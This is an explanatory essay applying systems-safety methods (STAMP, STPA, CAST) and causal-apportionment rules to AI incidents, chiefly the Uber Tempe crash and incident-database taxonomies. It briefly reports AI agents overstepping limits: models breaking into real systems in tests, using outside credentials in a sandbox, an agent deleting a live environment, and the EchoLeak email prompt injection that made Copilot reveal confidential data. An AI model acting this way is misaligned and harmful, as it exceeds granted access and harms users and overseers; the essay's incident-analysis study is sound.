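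Controllers also control other controllers. An operator runs a machine, managers direct the operator through training and rules, and a regulator directs the company through permits and inspections. In this control structure, instructions pass downward and information should pass back up. Managers have process models too, which may include the assumption that operators follow the rules.

Leveson's main example is a 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor by warming it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst inside. Earlier tests had found no reaction, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. As gas built up, an automatic device closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the exhaust system, which also trapped the gas. The reactor exploded even though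 every protective device had worked as designed.

Many older methods describe an accident as a chain of events in which one failure leads to the next. An engineer can then prevent the accident by making a part more reliable or by putting a barrier between two events. The British psychologist James Reason developed this idea into the Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is a slice of cheese with holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes come from mistakes made on the day of the accident and others from management decisions made years earlier, so the model allows for organizational causes.

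In the Swiss cheese model, layers of safeguards are most reassuring when they are independent. Three independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail only one time in 1,000. If one cost-cutting decision weakens all three, they may fail together far more often. Investigators using STAMP look for such connections, and for cases like Moerdijk, in which a safeguard worked as intended and made things worse. STAMP extends the older view, since a failed part is still one way to violate a constraint.

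Engineers apply STAMP through two methods. They use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for hazards before an accident occurs. They list the losses they want to prevent, draw the control structure, and ask whether each control action could lead to a hazard if a controller omitted it, took it when it shouldn't have, mistimed it, stopped it too soon or continued it too long. Then they work out what could lead a controller to make those dangerous mistakes. After an accident, they use Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) to examine why the control structure didn't prevent it.

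### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber operator was in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report doesn't use CAST, but it gives enough detail to apply the five steps that Walsh and Schulker (2025) set out in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*.

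CAST begins with the loss, the constraints and the events. The loss was Herzberg's death. The constraints were that the software had to keep the car a safe distance from people, wherever they crossed the road, and that somebody or something else had to stop the car in time if the software couldn't.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
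| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Traveling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and traveling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Traveling along the next lane |
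| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; one-second braking delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alarm sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the wheel |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no record of her walking steadily toward the car's lane. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software therefore tracked her for more than four seconds before it predicted a collision.

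By then, the car could avoid the pedestrian only by braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, which Uber's engineers had defined as an emergency. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not to soften the impact.

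The four seconds before the delay probably mattered more than the delay itself. The software also limited how suddenly the car could brake. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within those limits, it would have hit Herzberg at between 30 and 35 mph instead of 39.

### What each controller did and knew

The second step in CAST is to draw the control structure. The software drove the car, and the operator supervised the software. Uber's managers directed the operators and the engineers who wrote the software. Arizona decided who could test on its roads, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, issued guidance to developers. The analyst then asks what each controller did and why it seemed reasonable at the time.

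Uber required the operator to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. Her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she was looking down toward it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and respond.

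The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. People are poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails, a problem researchers call automation complacency. The NTSB considers her distraction a typical effect of it. Complacency can explain why her attention drifted, but it is a weaker explanation for her streaming a show, a deliberate choice that broke a rule she had been taught.

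Managers could have discovered the operator's phone use, because Uber had cameras facing its operators. But supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers before the crash. In the 11 months to February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its rule on phone use, retrained nine and dismissed nine. In the fall of 2017, it had also gone from two operators in each car to one, which let it run more cars. The second operator's job had been to record the software's mistakes, and a new tablet had made that easier.

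Uber's engineers had also set the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking to switch off whenever the test software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with its systems on, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three.

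Arizona knew very little about this. It required no application or safety plan for tests with a person in the car, so Uber submitted none. NHTSA invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but didn't evaluate them. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California.

### Flaws in the structure as a whole

The fourth step looks for problems that aren't visible in any one controller. One was that information about pedestrians didn't make it into the software's design. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber used motorized dummies to train them for this, but its engineers had not accounted for it in the software.

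The safeguards also depended on each other. The software's emergency design relied on an alert operator, but operators found it harder to stay alert when they seldom had to intervene. The Volvo's automatic braking and a second operator could have compensated for a lapse in attention, but Uber had removed both. Uber had a defensible reason for each decision, such as avoiding radar interference or having a simpler tablet. But it had no safety division or dedicated safety manager to consider the decisions' combined effect. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also did the safety manager's job.

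The road design was also contradictory. Signs on the median prohibited pedestrians from crossing, but decorative brickwork beside the signs looked like a path. The city later replaced the brickwork with rocks.

The last step in CAST is to identify improvements. Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. When it resumed, it kept the Volvo's safety systems on, removed the braking delay and made the software retain an object's history after reclassifying it. It also put two people in each car, monitored their attention in real time and created a safety department. The NTSB recommended that Arizona review developers' plans for managing risk before allowing tests. As of November 2019, other companies could still test there just as Uber had.

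### What a narrower reading would miss

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The NTSB included the software's errors in its findings, as a limitation that Uber should have expected and managed, but did not list them as a cause or contributing factor.

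A purely technical explanation would put those errors first, and good evidence supports it. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The crash therefore very probably would not have happened without the old software's errors. But software under development is bound to make more mistakes, and a company that fixed only the software's handling of pedestrians would still have one poorly supervised operator as the only backup.

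Good evidence also supports an explanation centered on the operator, because she would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe if she had been watching. Uber had already tried the obvious remedies, banning phones and dismissing nine other people for using them. A replacement would have had the same monotonous task and the same slim chance of being checked, and the car's only alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact. Some critics would call the operator a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for an automated system she barely controlled, though she could have taken control of this car by touching the brake.

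CAST explains how these causes are related, but it doesn't rank them. The NTSB ranked the operator's distraction above Uber's safety culture, and someone could accept every fact in its report and still reverse that order.

### Trials on AI systems

Walsh and Schulker, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, applied these ideas to 100 cases from the public AI Incident Database in which AI played a part in actual harm or a near miss. They found 7 kinds of loss and 14 hazards. The most common losses were injury or death and property damage, and others included loss of freedom and loss of income or benefits. None of the losses or hazards was specific to AI. For example, a self-driving car that gets too close to a pedestrian creates the same hazard as a human driver who does, although the reasons and remedies may differ.

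They then applied CAST to a program that chose patients for extra care. A model scored patients by predicted insurance costs, as a proxy for medical need. The program automatically enrolled those above the 97th percentile, and doctors evaluated those above the 55th. Black patients in the program were sicker than white patients with the same score, which suggested that others who needed the care were not getting it. Some groups use less care than they need, so their past costs understate how ill they are.

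Walsh and Schulker concluded that administrators had approved a model they couldn't inspect, that engineers knew too little about the medical context, and that neither received feedback on how well the scores worked. They recommended involving medical experts, publishing results by group, and predicting something other than cost, such as the number of chronic conditions. The last recommendation changes the model itself, so a sociotechnical analysis can lead to a technical fix. Walsh and Schulker doubted that giving doctors the final decision would be enough, because doctors may trust the model too much or share its bias.

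In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) used STPA on AI systems based on linear regression, reinforcement learning and generative language models. They found that its main concepts and steps applied to all three with a few adaptations. The analysis could reveal hazards that build up from several smaller problems, and it could connect each harm to people able to reduce it. This is evidence that STPA can be used on very different models, but not that it prevents more harm than other methods.

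*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that, for the most capable models, STPA can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss. Developers' published safety frameworks did not describe any structured method in detail. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) used STPA to list ways in which people could lose control of an AI system. Its detailed analysis covered a simple arrangement with a human controller and left out management and regulation, although STAMP adds most to a technical account at those layers. The paper also warns that no method can guarantee finding every hazard.

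### Objections to the method

Anyone who draws a control structure after an accident already knows which constraint mattered. To limit this hindsight bias, analysts using CAST ask what people knew at the time, but they can't eliminate it. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and the company's records show no earlier collision with a pedestrian. Even so, a hindsight objection about the risk of people crossing away from crosswalks is weak, because Uber trained its operators for that. The objection is more persuasive against a claim that somebody should have noticed that reclassifying an object erased its history.

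The work also takes time and expertise. In response, Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose correction would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Google can easily spare two engineers, but a small company that uses somebody else's model may not be able to. Mylius accepts that the results depend on expert judgment, but argues that numerical estimates are no better when a risk has no precedent.

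Lack of inside information is a bigger obstacle for AI incidents. The official report on Moerdijk didn't explain why the plant's control software gave operators so little help during a restart, and Leveson could only guess at some of management's reasons. The NTSB had Uber's sensor logs, video and interviews with staff, but most entries in incident databases rest on news articles. An analyst could draw a control structure for the Kiro outage at Amazon, but would have to guess why the engineer's role was so broad.

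STAMP is hard to refute because every accident violates some constraint that somebody might have enforced, so an analyst can always report a failure of control. The findings of a particular analysis are easier to test. For example, if Volvo's simulation had shown that its braking system would have made no difference, the decision to switch the system off would have mattered much less.

Researchers can also test whether STPA finds hazards that other methods miss. Leveson describes a study at a fertilizer plant that compared STPA with HAZOP, the chemical industry's usual method, which looks for deviations from normal operation. The HAZOP team recommended 436 actions but missed a design flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that knew nothing of the fire found the flaw with fewer than half the people and in less than half the time. The result is encouraging, but the researchers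 chose a plant where HAZOP had already missed a flaw, so the test could hardly have favored HAZOP. Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons have been done.

A difficulty specific to AI is describing what a neural network "believes" about the process it controls. In Tempe the process model was easy to read because the software recorded a category and a predicted path for every object. A large language model produces no such record, so analysts have to infer its process model from its actions or its written reasoning, and that reasoning may not reflect what produced its behavior.

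Barrett and colleagues point out that people are also black boxes, and that STPA has long dealt with people. The comparison is partly fair. The Tempe operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she hadn't. Still, investigators know far more about how human attention fails than about how a new model fails.

The difficulty matters because the repair can depend on why the failure happened. If the Claude models that broke into real systems during tests mistook the internet for a simulation, clearer feedback about their surroundings might be enough. If they had evidence that the systems were real but discounted it, the developer has to change the model. Anthropic could investigate the cause because it had the models and their records, access that outside analysts rarely have.

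## What incident databases count as a cause

Several researchers have sorted the incidents in public databases by cause and counted them. The strong technical and sociotechnical claims are about most incidents, rather than a few well-documented ones such as the Tempe crash, so these counts are relevant to both. However, the counts support different conclusions.

### Three ways of counting

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts incidents into six "mechanisms". In three of them, someone intends harm and designs a system to cause it, misuses an ordinary system or attacks one. In the other three, the harm is unintentional. The AI may fail, through errors, malfunctions, declining performance or biased output; the people supervising it may fail to correct it; or a system that works may do harm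 because of where an organization deploys it. In Chicago, for example, microphones that detect gunfire doubled the number of gunfire reports police had to attend, to about 70 a day, and officers then reached emergency callers more slowly.

Li and colleagues studied only generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. Two coders classified most incidents independently and then settled their disagreements. They recorded every failure that applied and grouped the failures by stage: design (such as collecting people's data without consent), development and evaluation (such as a model that invents facts), release, and use. If a report didn't establish whether anyone had been harmed, they assumed someone had. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as if the decision had been wrong.

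*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) introduced the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy. It records what a system was for, how its developers built it, and which technical faults may explain the harm. News reports seldom describe the technology, so annotators infer the likely methods and faults from earlier incidents with the same kind of system. They mark each label as "known" or "potential".

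| Study | Incidents | Causes it can record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann | 200 chosen at random, any AI | Technical, human and contextual | AI failure in 89; another 48 are either harm by design or misuse |
| Li and colleagues | 499, generative AI only | Technical and human, closest to the harm | Use in 301, development and evaluation in 118, design in 112, release in 9 |
| Pittaras and McGregor | 41, any AI | Technical only | 3.78 technical causes per incident; 51 percent of all labels only "potential" |

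All three studies allow several causes per incident, which is why the four figures for generative AI add up to 540. AI failure is Hoffmann's largest category, at 44.5 percent of a random sample of 200 incidents, so its share of the whole database is plausibly between 38 and 51 percent. Hoffmann still concludes that technical fixes to models will not be enough, which is reasonable because 111 of the 200 incidents involved no AI failure.

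### Why the results differ

Whether malicious use counts as a cause makes the largest difference. Li and colleagues found malicious use in 198 incidents. Their other use-related failures are undisclosed or unwelcome use (80), improper use (23) and disputes over whether anyone used AI at all (7). Excluding malicious use would reduce the total for use from 301 to at most 110, which would put it below development and evaluation (118) instead of above.

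Malicious use is so common in this sample partly because it includes only incidents involving generative AI. A fraudster can do much more with a voice generator than with a driver-assistance system. Li and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study of 639 incidents, which covered many kinds of AI and found that most of the harm was not malicious.

Coding the cause closest to the harm also favors human causes, because a person often acts after the model does. Only 13 of the 499 incidents have a failed safety guardrail among their causes. That figure may not include cases where an app's developer decided to leave guardrails out, because there was no guardrail to fail.

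Allowing several labels avoids some arbitrary choices. When lawyers filed court decisions that a model had invented, Li and colleagues recorded both the invention and the lawyer's improper use, and they considered both necessary for the harm. With only one label, they would have had to count all these cases as either technical or human. But listing both causes doesn't show which mattered more.

None of the categories quite matches the two explanations. "AI failure" is broader than a model defect. One of Hoffmann's examples is a program that Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and miscalculated the hours of more than 19 percent of recipients. Despite continuing complaints, neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit made them inspect the software. The agency's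 failure to investigate was arguably as important as the error, but it is easy to miss in a count of AI failures. "Use" is also broader than an organizational failure, because it includes a scammer working alone.

### The English-test case

One incident can receive very different labels under these schemes. The BBC's *The English test that ruined thousands of lives* (2022) recounts how BBC reporters secretly filmed a London test center in 2014 supplying paid stand-ins for an English exam that many foreign students took to get a visa. The British government asked the exam's owner, the American nonprofit Educational Testing Service (ETS), to assess the scale of the cheating. ETS used voice recognition software to look for the same voice on several recordings, which would suggest that one stand-in had taken the test for several people.

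*Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019), by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, reports that the software flagged 58,464 of 66,471 tests, or 88 percent. Two people listened to each flagged recording. They upheld 58 percent of the flags and had at least some doubt about the other 42 percent. ETS then changed some results to match the pattern at the test center. It classed 33,663 British tests as "invalid" and 22,476 as "questionable", and cleared 2,222.

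The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, revoked the visas of people with invalid results. By March 2019, at least 11,000 people who had taken the test had left the country, though some may have left for other reasons.

Nobody knows how many of the accused were innocent. The National Audit Office thinks large-scale cheating was likely, and courts convicted 25 people of organizing or assisting it. An expert working for the National Union of Students said the software could have been wrong in up to 20 percent of cases and the listeners in up to 30 percent. The government's expert put the share of wrongly accused people well below 1 percent, but based that estimate on an error rate measured on a different test. Neither expert knew what software ETS had used, and ETS had run no pilot or control group.

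Hoffmann classes the incident as a failure of human oversight and suggests that the listeners trusted the software too much. Hoffmann says the software flagged 97 percent of the recordings, but that is the National Audit Office's figure for the share of British tests that ETS classed as invalid or questionable after the human checks. The correction weakens Hoffmann's suggestion, because listeners who doubted 42 percent of the flags were not simply deferring to the software. The more serious lapse in oversight may have been at the Home Office, which revoked visas for two years before it asked an expert to assess the evidence.

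Li and colleagues' study excludes the case because voice-recognition software doesn't generate anything. If it had included the case, the closest label would probably have been "improper use", which covers users who fail to review a system's output properly.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 162* lists the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy among those applied to the case, but shows no labels from it. The taxonomy has no label for the Home Office's decision, so an annotator would have to choose a technical fault, such as poor accuracy on certain recordings, and could hardly mark it as more than "potential".

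A fourth scheme, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), records whether the main cause was an AI or a human and whether the harm was intentional. Software using this scheme classified the case as "AI" and "unintentional". An earlier copy of the same record in the AI Incident Database has "human" and "intentional". Both versions describe the same events and cite the same BBC article.

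The article also describes causes that these labels don't capture. Two people who had worked for ETS in Britain said that managers blocked their efforts to close fraudulent test centers, and that the managers feared losing fees. One also said that some centers secretly controlled the test computers from another room. A lawyer told the BBC that such centers could have replaced honest candidates' tests with their own recordings. The software could then have recognized a repeated voice correctly while ETS accused someone who had never cheated. The fault would be that the recording was linked to the wrong person, which better voice recognition would not fix.

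### What investigators look for

Safety researchers have found a similar problem in other industries. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel examined eight accident investigation manuals. Each contained an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen. They concluded that the causes investigators find reflect these assumptions, and that organizations then tend to fix whatever the investigators found.

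Their evidence came from manuals, not from an experiment in which several teams investigated the same accident, so it can't show how much an investigator's assumptions change the result. But the effect is clear in the most extreme case, where annotators can record only technical causes and so will find no others. The results of the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy are therefore not evidence that technical causes are more common than other causes. Pittaras and McGregor don't claim that they are, and planned to add other perspectives.

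Sidhu and colleagues see an advantage in having several taxonomies, because each can answer a different question. They note that nobody has applied any of the taxonomies to the whole AI Incident Database, and that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. A researcher who wants to compare technical and organizational causes would need a scheme that has people look equally hard for both, and should have several people apply it separately to see how often they agree.

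### Which incidents reach a database

Even perfect coding of incidents could not correct for what journalists leave out. Hoffmann expects the press to overreport attention-grabbing incidents and underreport harm from systems that work as intended. Li and colleagues suspect that deepfakes get too much coverage and that problems in development get too little, because companies have little reason to publicize what they find in their own tests. Harm that builds up gradually, such as the effect of relying on AI for schoolwork, rarely produces an event to report.

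Uneven reporting can reverse the ranking of incident types in a database. Suppose journalists report one in 10 deepfake frauds but only one in 100 mistaken benefit decisions. A database with 200 of the frauds and 100 of the mistakes would then represent 2,000 frauds and 10,000 mistakes. Nobody knows the real reporting rates, so researchers can't correct the totals in this way. A larger sample from the same newspapers would have the same bias.

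The press also sees some causes more easily than others. A reporter can quote a chatbot's answer or interview a victim, but usually can't inspect training data or read the minutes of a launch meeting. Public records are therefore likely to omit the deeper causes, both technical and sociotechnical.

Database entries also vary in how much harm they represent. The English-test case, with its tens of thousands of suspect results, has a single entry. One customer's dispute with Air Canada over a bereavement fare would also count as one. Counting people harmed instead of entries could change the ranking of causes.

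The counts support the weak forms of both explanations, because technical faults and human or organizational failures both appear repeatedly. They give less support to the strong claims about causes. AI failure, a broader category than model defects, appears in 45 percent of Hoffmann's sample, and failures of development and evaluation appear in 24 percent of Li and colleagues' sample, so the counts alone don't show that model defects cause most incidents. The 301 use-related incidents don't establish the strong sociotechnical claim either, because most involve malicious users and none of the coding schemes has a category for deadlines, budgets or management pressure.

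Nor do the counts include what each repair would cost, so they can't decide where a given effort would prevent the most harm.

### Capability and harm

Hoffmann also concludes that, so far, the risk of harm "correlates only weakly with model capabilities". The evidence is a series of examples, such as the Arkansas program, in which simple, single-purpose systems did serious harm. The report gives no correlation coefficient and doesn't compare harm at different levels of capability.

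Such a comparison requires figures on how much people use each system. Suppose a simple scoring program and a powerful chatbot each appear in 50 incidents. If the program made one million decisions and the chatbot gave one billion answers, the program did harm 1,000 times as often per use. If the usage figures were reversed, the chatbot would be riskier. The database contains no usage figures, so readers can't use it to tell these two cases apart.

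A more capable model might cause harm less often but be able to cause much greater harm, and an average over past incidents is little help in estimating the risk of a rare disaster that hasn't happened. Most of the systems in the database are far less capable than the best models of late 2026, so a weak correlation in the older data might not hold for those newer models.

Controlled tests can provide the rate of misbehavior that incident counts lack, because the tester knows how many opportunities each model had to misbehave. In Anthropic's weakened sandbox, the newer Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in far fewer scenarios than Mythos 5, although it was better at finding software bugs. This supports Hoffmann's view that more capable models are not necessarily more prone to do harm, but it is only one comparison.

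In the discussion section, Hoffmann makes the more modest claim that a system's tendency to do harm is "not always tied" to its capabilities. The examples are enough to establish that, and they are also a good reason not to regulate only the models that took the most computing power to train, since such a rule would have missed the Arkansas program.

### What better records would contain

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a framework for incidents in which an AI system acts through tools such as a browser or a bank account. They distinguish three kinds of cause:

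- System factors come from how developers built the agent. They include its training data, its standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools.
- Contextual factors come from the particular task. They include an ambiguous request, excessive access or a web page with hidden instructions.
- Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. The term doesn't imply that the agent thinks like a person.

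Cognitive errors are closest to the harm, but system and contextual factors lead to them. An investigator who labels a cause as "the agent misunderstood the request" should therefore go on to ask what in the agent or its surroundings led to the misunderstanding.

The framework matches each kind of cause with the records needed to test it. Activity logs contain the instructions an agent received, what it read, its written reasoning and what it did. System documents describe the exact version and any recent changes. Information about tools includes their permissions and any error messages. Investigators may also need access to the same version of the model to try to reproduce the incident.

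Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for these records with EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data, even if the user did nothing. Public accounts establish that Copilot's filters failed, but not whether the model mistook the attacker's instructions for the user's or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The first problem might require separating emails from commands more clearly, and the second might require different training. The model's written reasoning could help distinguish the two, though it isn't always reliable.

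Much of this information is private. Ezell and colleagues propose that public reports contain edited logs and that developers keep the complete logs for investigators. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, which is too short for investigating harm discovered months later. Some business customers of OpenAI and Anthropic have agreements that the companies will not store this data. Keeping everything for years would help investigators but expose users to leaks, so Ezell and colleagues recommend longer storage mainly for risky uses, such as financial decisions. New legal duties to report serious incidents could make companies hand over some of this private information.

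The framework omits supervision and organizational influences, which are separate levels in the aviation accident investigation method it borrows from. Its three categories describe the agent and its task, so an investigator who used only those categories could learn that an agent had too much access without learning who approved that access or why. Sidhu and colleagues would add records of oversight arrangements, approvals, known risks and changes made after deployment.

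For the Kiro outage, activity logs could show whether the tool had any sign that customers depended on the environment it deleted. Approval records could show who gave the engineer's role such broad permissions. To estimate how often Kiro makes such a choice, researchers would also need to know how many times it did no harm in similar situations.

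## Dividing causal weight between model and deployment

An incident database can record that a model and an organization both contributed to an incident, but not how much each contributed. When the two causes interact, as they usually do in AI incidents, even complete facts don't determine each one's share of the harm. Dividing the harm also requires a rule, and different reasonable rules give different answers. In these cases, the common claim that an incident was "mostly the model's fault" depends on which rule is used.

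### Four incident rates

The but-for test is one form of the counterfactual test, which changes one factor and holds everything else fixed. Applying the counterfactual test to many tasks instead of a single event gives the difference between the incident rates with and without the change.

Suppose many companies use a coding agent that can change live systems. The agent runs on a flawed model that tends to choose drastic fixes in some companies, and on a sound model in others. Some companies also give the agent loose permissions, as AWS did before the Kiro outage. The table shows invented incident counts per 10,000 tasks.

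| | Loose permissions | Tight permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed model | 40 | 2 |
| Sound model | 4 | 1 |

The worst combination of model and permissions produces 39 more incidents than the best. Starting from the worst, replacing only the model reduces the rate from 40 to 4, which removes 36 of the 39 excess incidents, or 92 percent. Tightening only the permissions reduces it from 40 to 2, which removes 38, or 97 percent. Both calculations are correct, even though the percentages add up to about 190. A critic of the developer can therefore blame the model for 92 percent of the excess, while a critic of the deployers can blame permissions for 97 percent.

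Starting from the best combination, a sound model with tight permissions, gives very different figures. Introducing the flawed model alone adds 1 incident and loosening the permissions alone adds 3, so the separate effects account for only 4 of the 39 additional incidents. The other 35 occur only when a flawed model has loose permissions. Multiplying the two effects doesn't account for the total either. The flaw doubles the rate under tight permissions, and loose permissions quadruple it for a sound model, which together would give 8 incidents instead of 40.

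Dividing causal weight into shares makes sense when the effects are additive. If the flawed model always added 10 incidents and loose permissions always added 29, the incident rate would be 1 with neither problem, 11 with only the flawed model, 30 with only loose permissions, and 40 with both. The model's share of the excess would be 10 out of 39, or 26 percent, regardless of which problem was fixed first. But a model's bad choice usually does harm only if something lets it through, so there is little reason to expect additive effects in AI incidents.

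### Bricks and mortar

The general argument comes from genetics. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 article, describes two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Lewontin concludes that when causes interact to produce a single event, nobody can assign a quantity to each cause. For example, it makes no sense to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment.

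The philosopher Elliott Sober developed this argument in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988). He distinguished asking how much each cause contributed to an effect from asking which cause made more difference. The second question can have an answer when the first doesn't. In the example, if both factors start in their worst state, tightening permissions makes slightly more difference than replacing the model, but this doesn't mean that permissions contributed more to any particular incident.

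Geneticists had tried to avoid the problem by asking how much of the variation in height across a population is associated with genetic variation. Lewontin objects that the answer depends on which genes and environments the population contains. Similarly, the average effect of the coding agent's flawed model depends on how many companies have loose permissions. If 90 percent do, switching all companies from the sound model to the flawed one adds an average of 32.5 incidents per 10,000 tasks. If only 10 percent do, the same switch adds 4.5.

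A factor's share of the variation in incident rates is also a bad guide to what to change. If every company had loose permissions, all the differences between their incident rates would come from the model. Yet a company with the flawed model would prevent more incidents by tightening its permissions (38) than by replacing the model (36). Lewontin makes the same point about inherited disorders of metabolism, which doctors can treat by changing the patient's environment even when the difference between patients and healthy people is wholly genetic.

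Some philosophers are more optimistic about measuring causes. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, notes wide agreement that single cases can't be divided between genes and environment, but thinks one factor may well account for more of the variation in a population. He criticizes the usual statistical method and later proposed a different measure of causal strength. *Brute Luck and Responsibility* (2010) goes further and bases partial responsibility for an outcome on partial causal contribution, though it acknowledges that the account relies on many controversial claims. Applying such an account to the coding agent still requires a rule for the 35 incidents that require both factors.

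### The Shapley division

The best-known rule comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for dividing a group's gains among its members. Each factor's share is the amount it adds when it changes, averaged over every order in which the factors could change.

With two factors there are two orders. If the model becomes flawed first, it adds 1 incident, and loosening the permissions then adds 38. If the permissions become loose first, they add 3, and the flawed model then adds 36. The averages are

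model: (1 + 36) / 2 = 18.5

permissions: (3 + 38) / 2 = 20.5

Each factor gets its separate effect plus half of the 35 shared incidents. The two amounts add up to 39, so the model's share is 47 percent and the permissions' share is 53 percent.

Splitting the shared incidents equally is an assumption that the four rates don't require. Someone could instead divide them in proportion to the separate effects, which are 1 for the model and 3 for the permissions. The model would then get 9.75 of the shared incidents and the permissions 29.25, and the model's share would fall from 47 to 25 percent. Shapley's rule has the advantage of treating the factors alike, but developers and deployers are often arguing about whether they deserve equal treatment.

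The result also depends on how many factors an analyst lists. Suppose that loose permissions consist of a broad role and a missing second approval, and that correcting either one has the same effect as tight permissions. An analyst who lists these separately has three factors and six orders. The model's share falls to 12.7 incidents, or 32 percent, and the two organizational factors together get 68 percent, even though no incident rate has changed. An analyst who instead split the model's flaw into two necessary parts could raise the model's share.

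Finally, the division depends on which case is chosen as the baseline. The example uses a sound model with tight permissions, and leaves the one incident that still occurs in that case unassigned. If tight permissions were so inconvenient that hardly any company used them, a developer's critics might reasonably choose a sound model with loose permissions instead. There would then be 36 incidents above the baseline, all due to the model.

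A Shapley figure can still be useful if its assumptions are clear. For instance, the 18.5 incidents assigned to the model are also its average effect in a population where half the companies have loose permissions, though few real populations will be split evenly.

### When both factors were needed, and when either was enough

In 2004 two computer scientists proposed a measure for single events. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, count how many other things would have had to be different before the factor in question became decisive. If the smallest such number is *N*, the factor's degree of responsibility is

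1 / (*N* + 1).

When a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. When the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of 1.

Suppose an agent deletes a live database because its model chose to and its permissions allowed it. The database would have survived if either factor had been absent, so *N* is 0 and the degree is 1 for both the model's choice and the permissions.

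Suppose a benefits agency wrongly stops a woman's payments. A model flagged her honest claim as fraudulent, and on the same day a clerk recorded her form as missing when it wasn't. Either mistake alone would have stopped the payments. Under the but-for test, neither mistake was a cause, because the other would have stopped the payments anyway, and that can't be right. Chockler and Halpern solve the problem by also considering what would have happened without the other mistake. Each mistake becomes decisive after one change, the removal of the other, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

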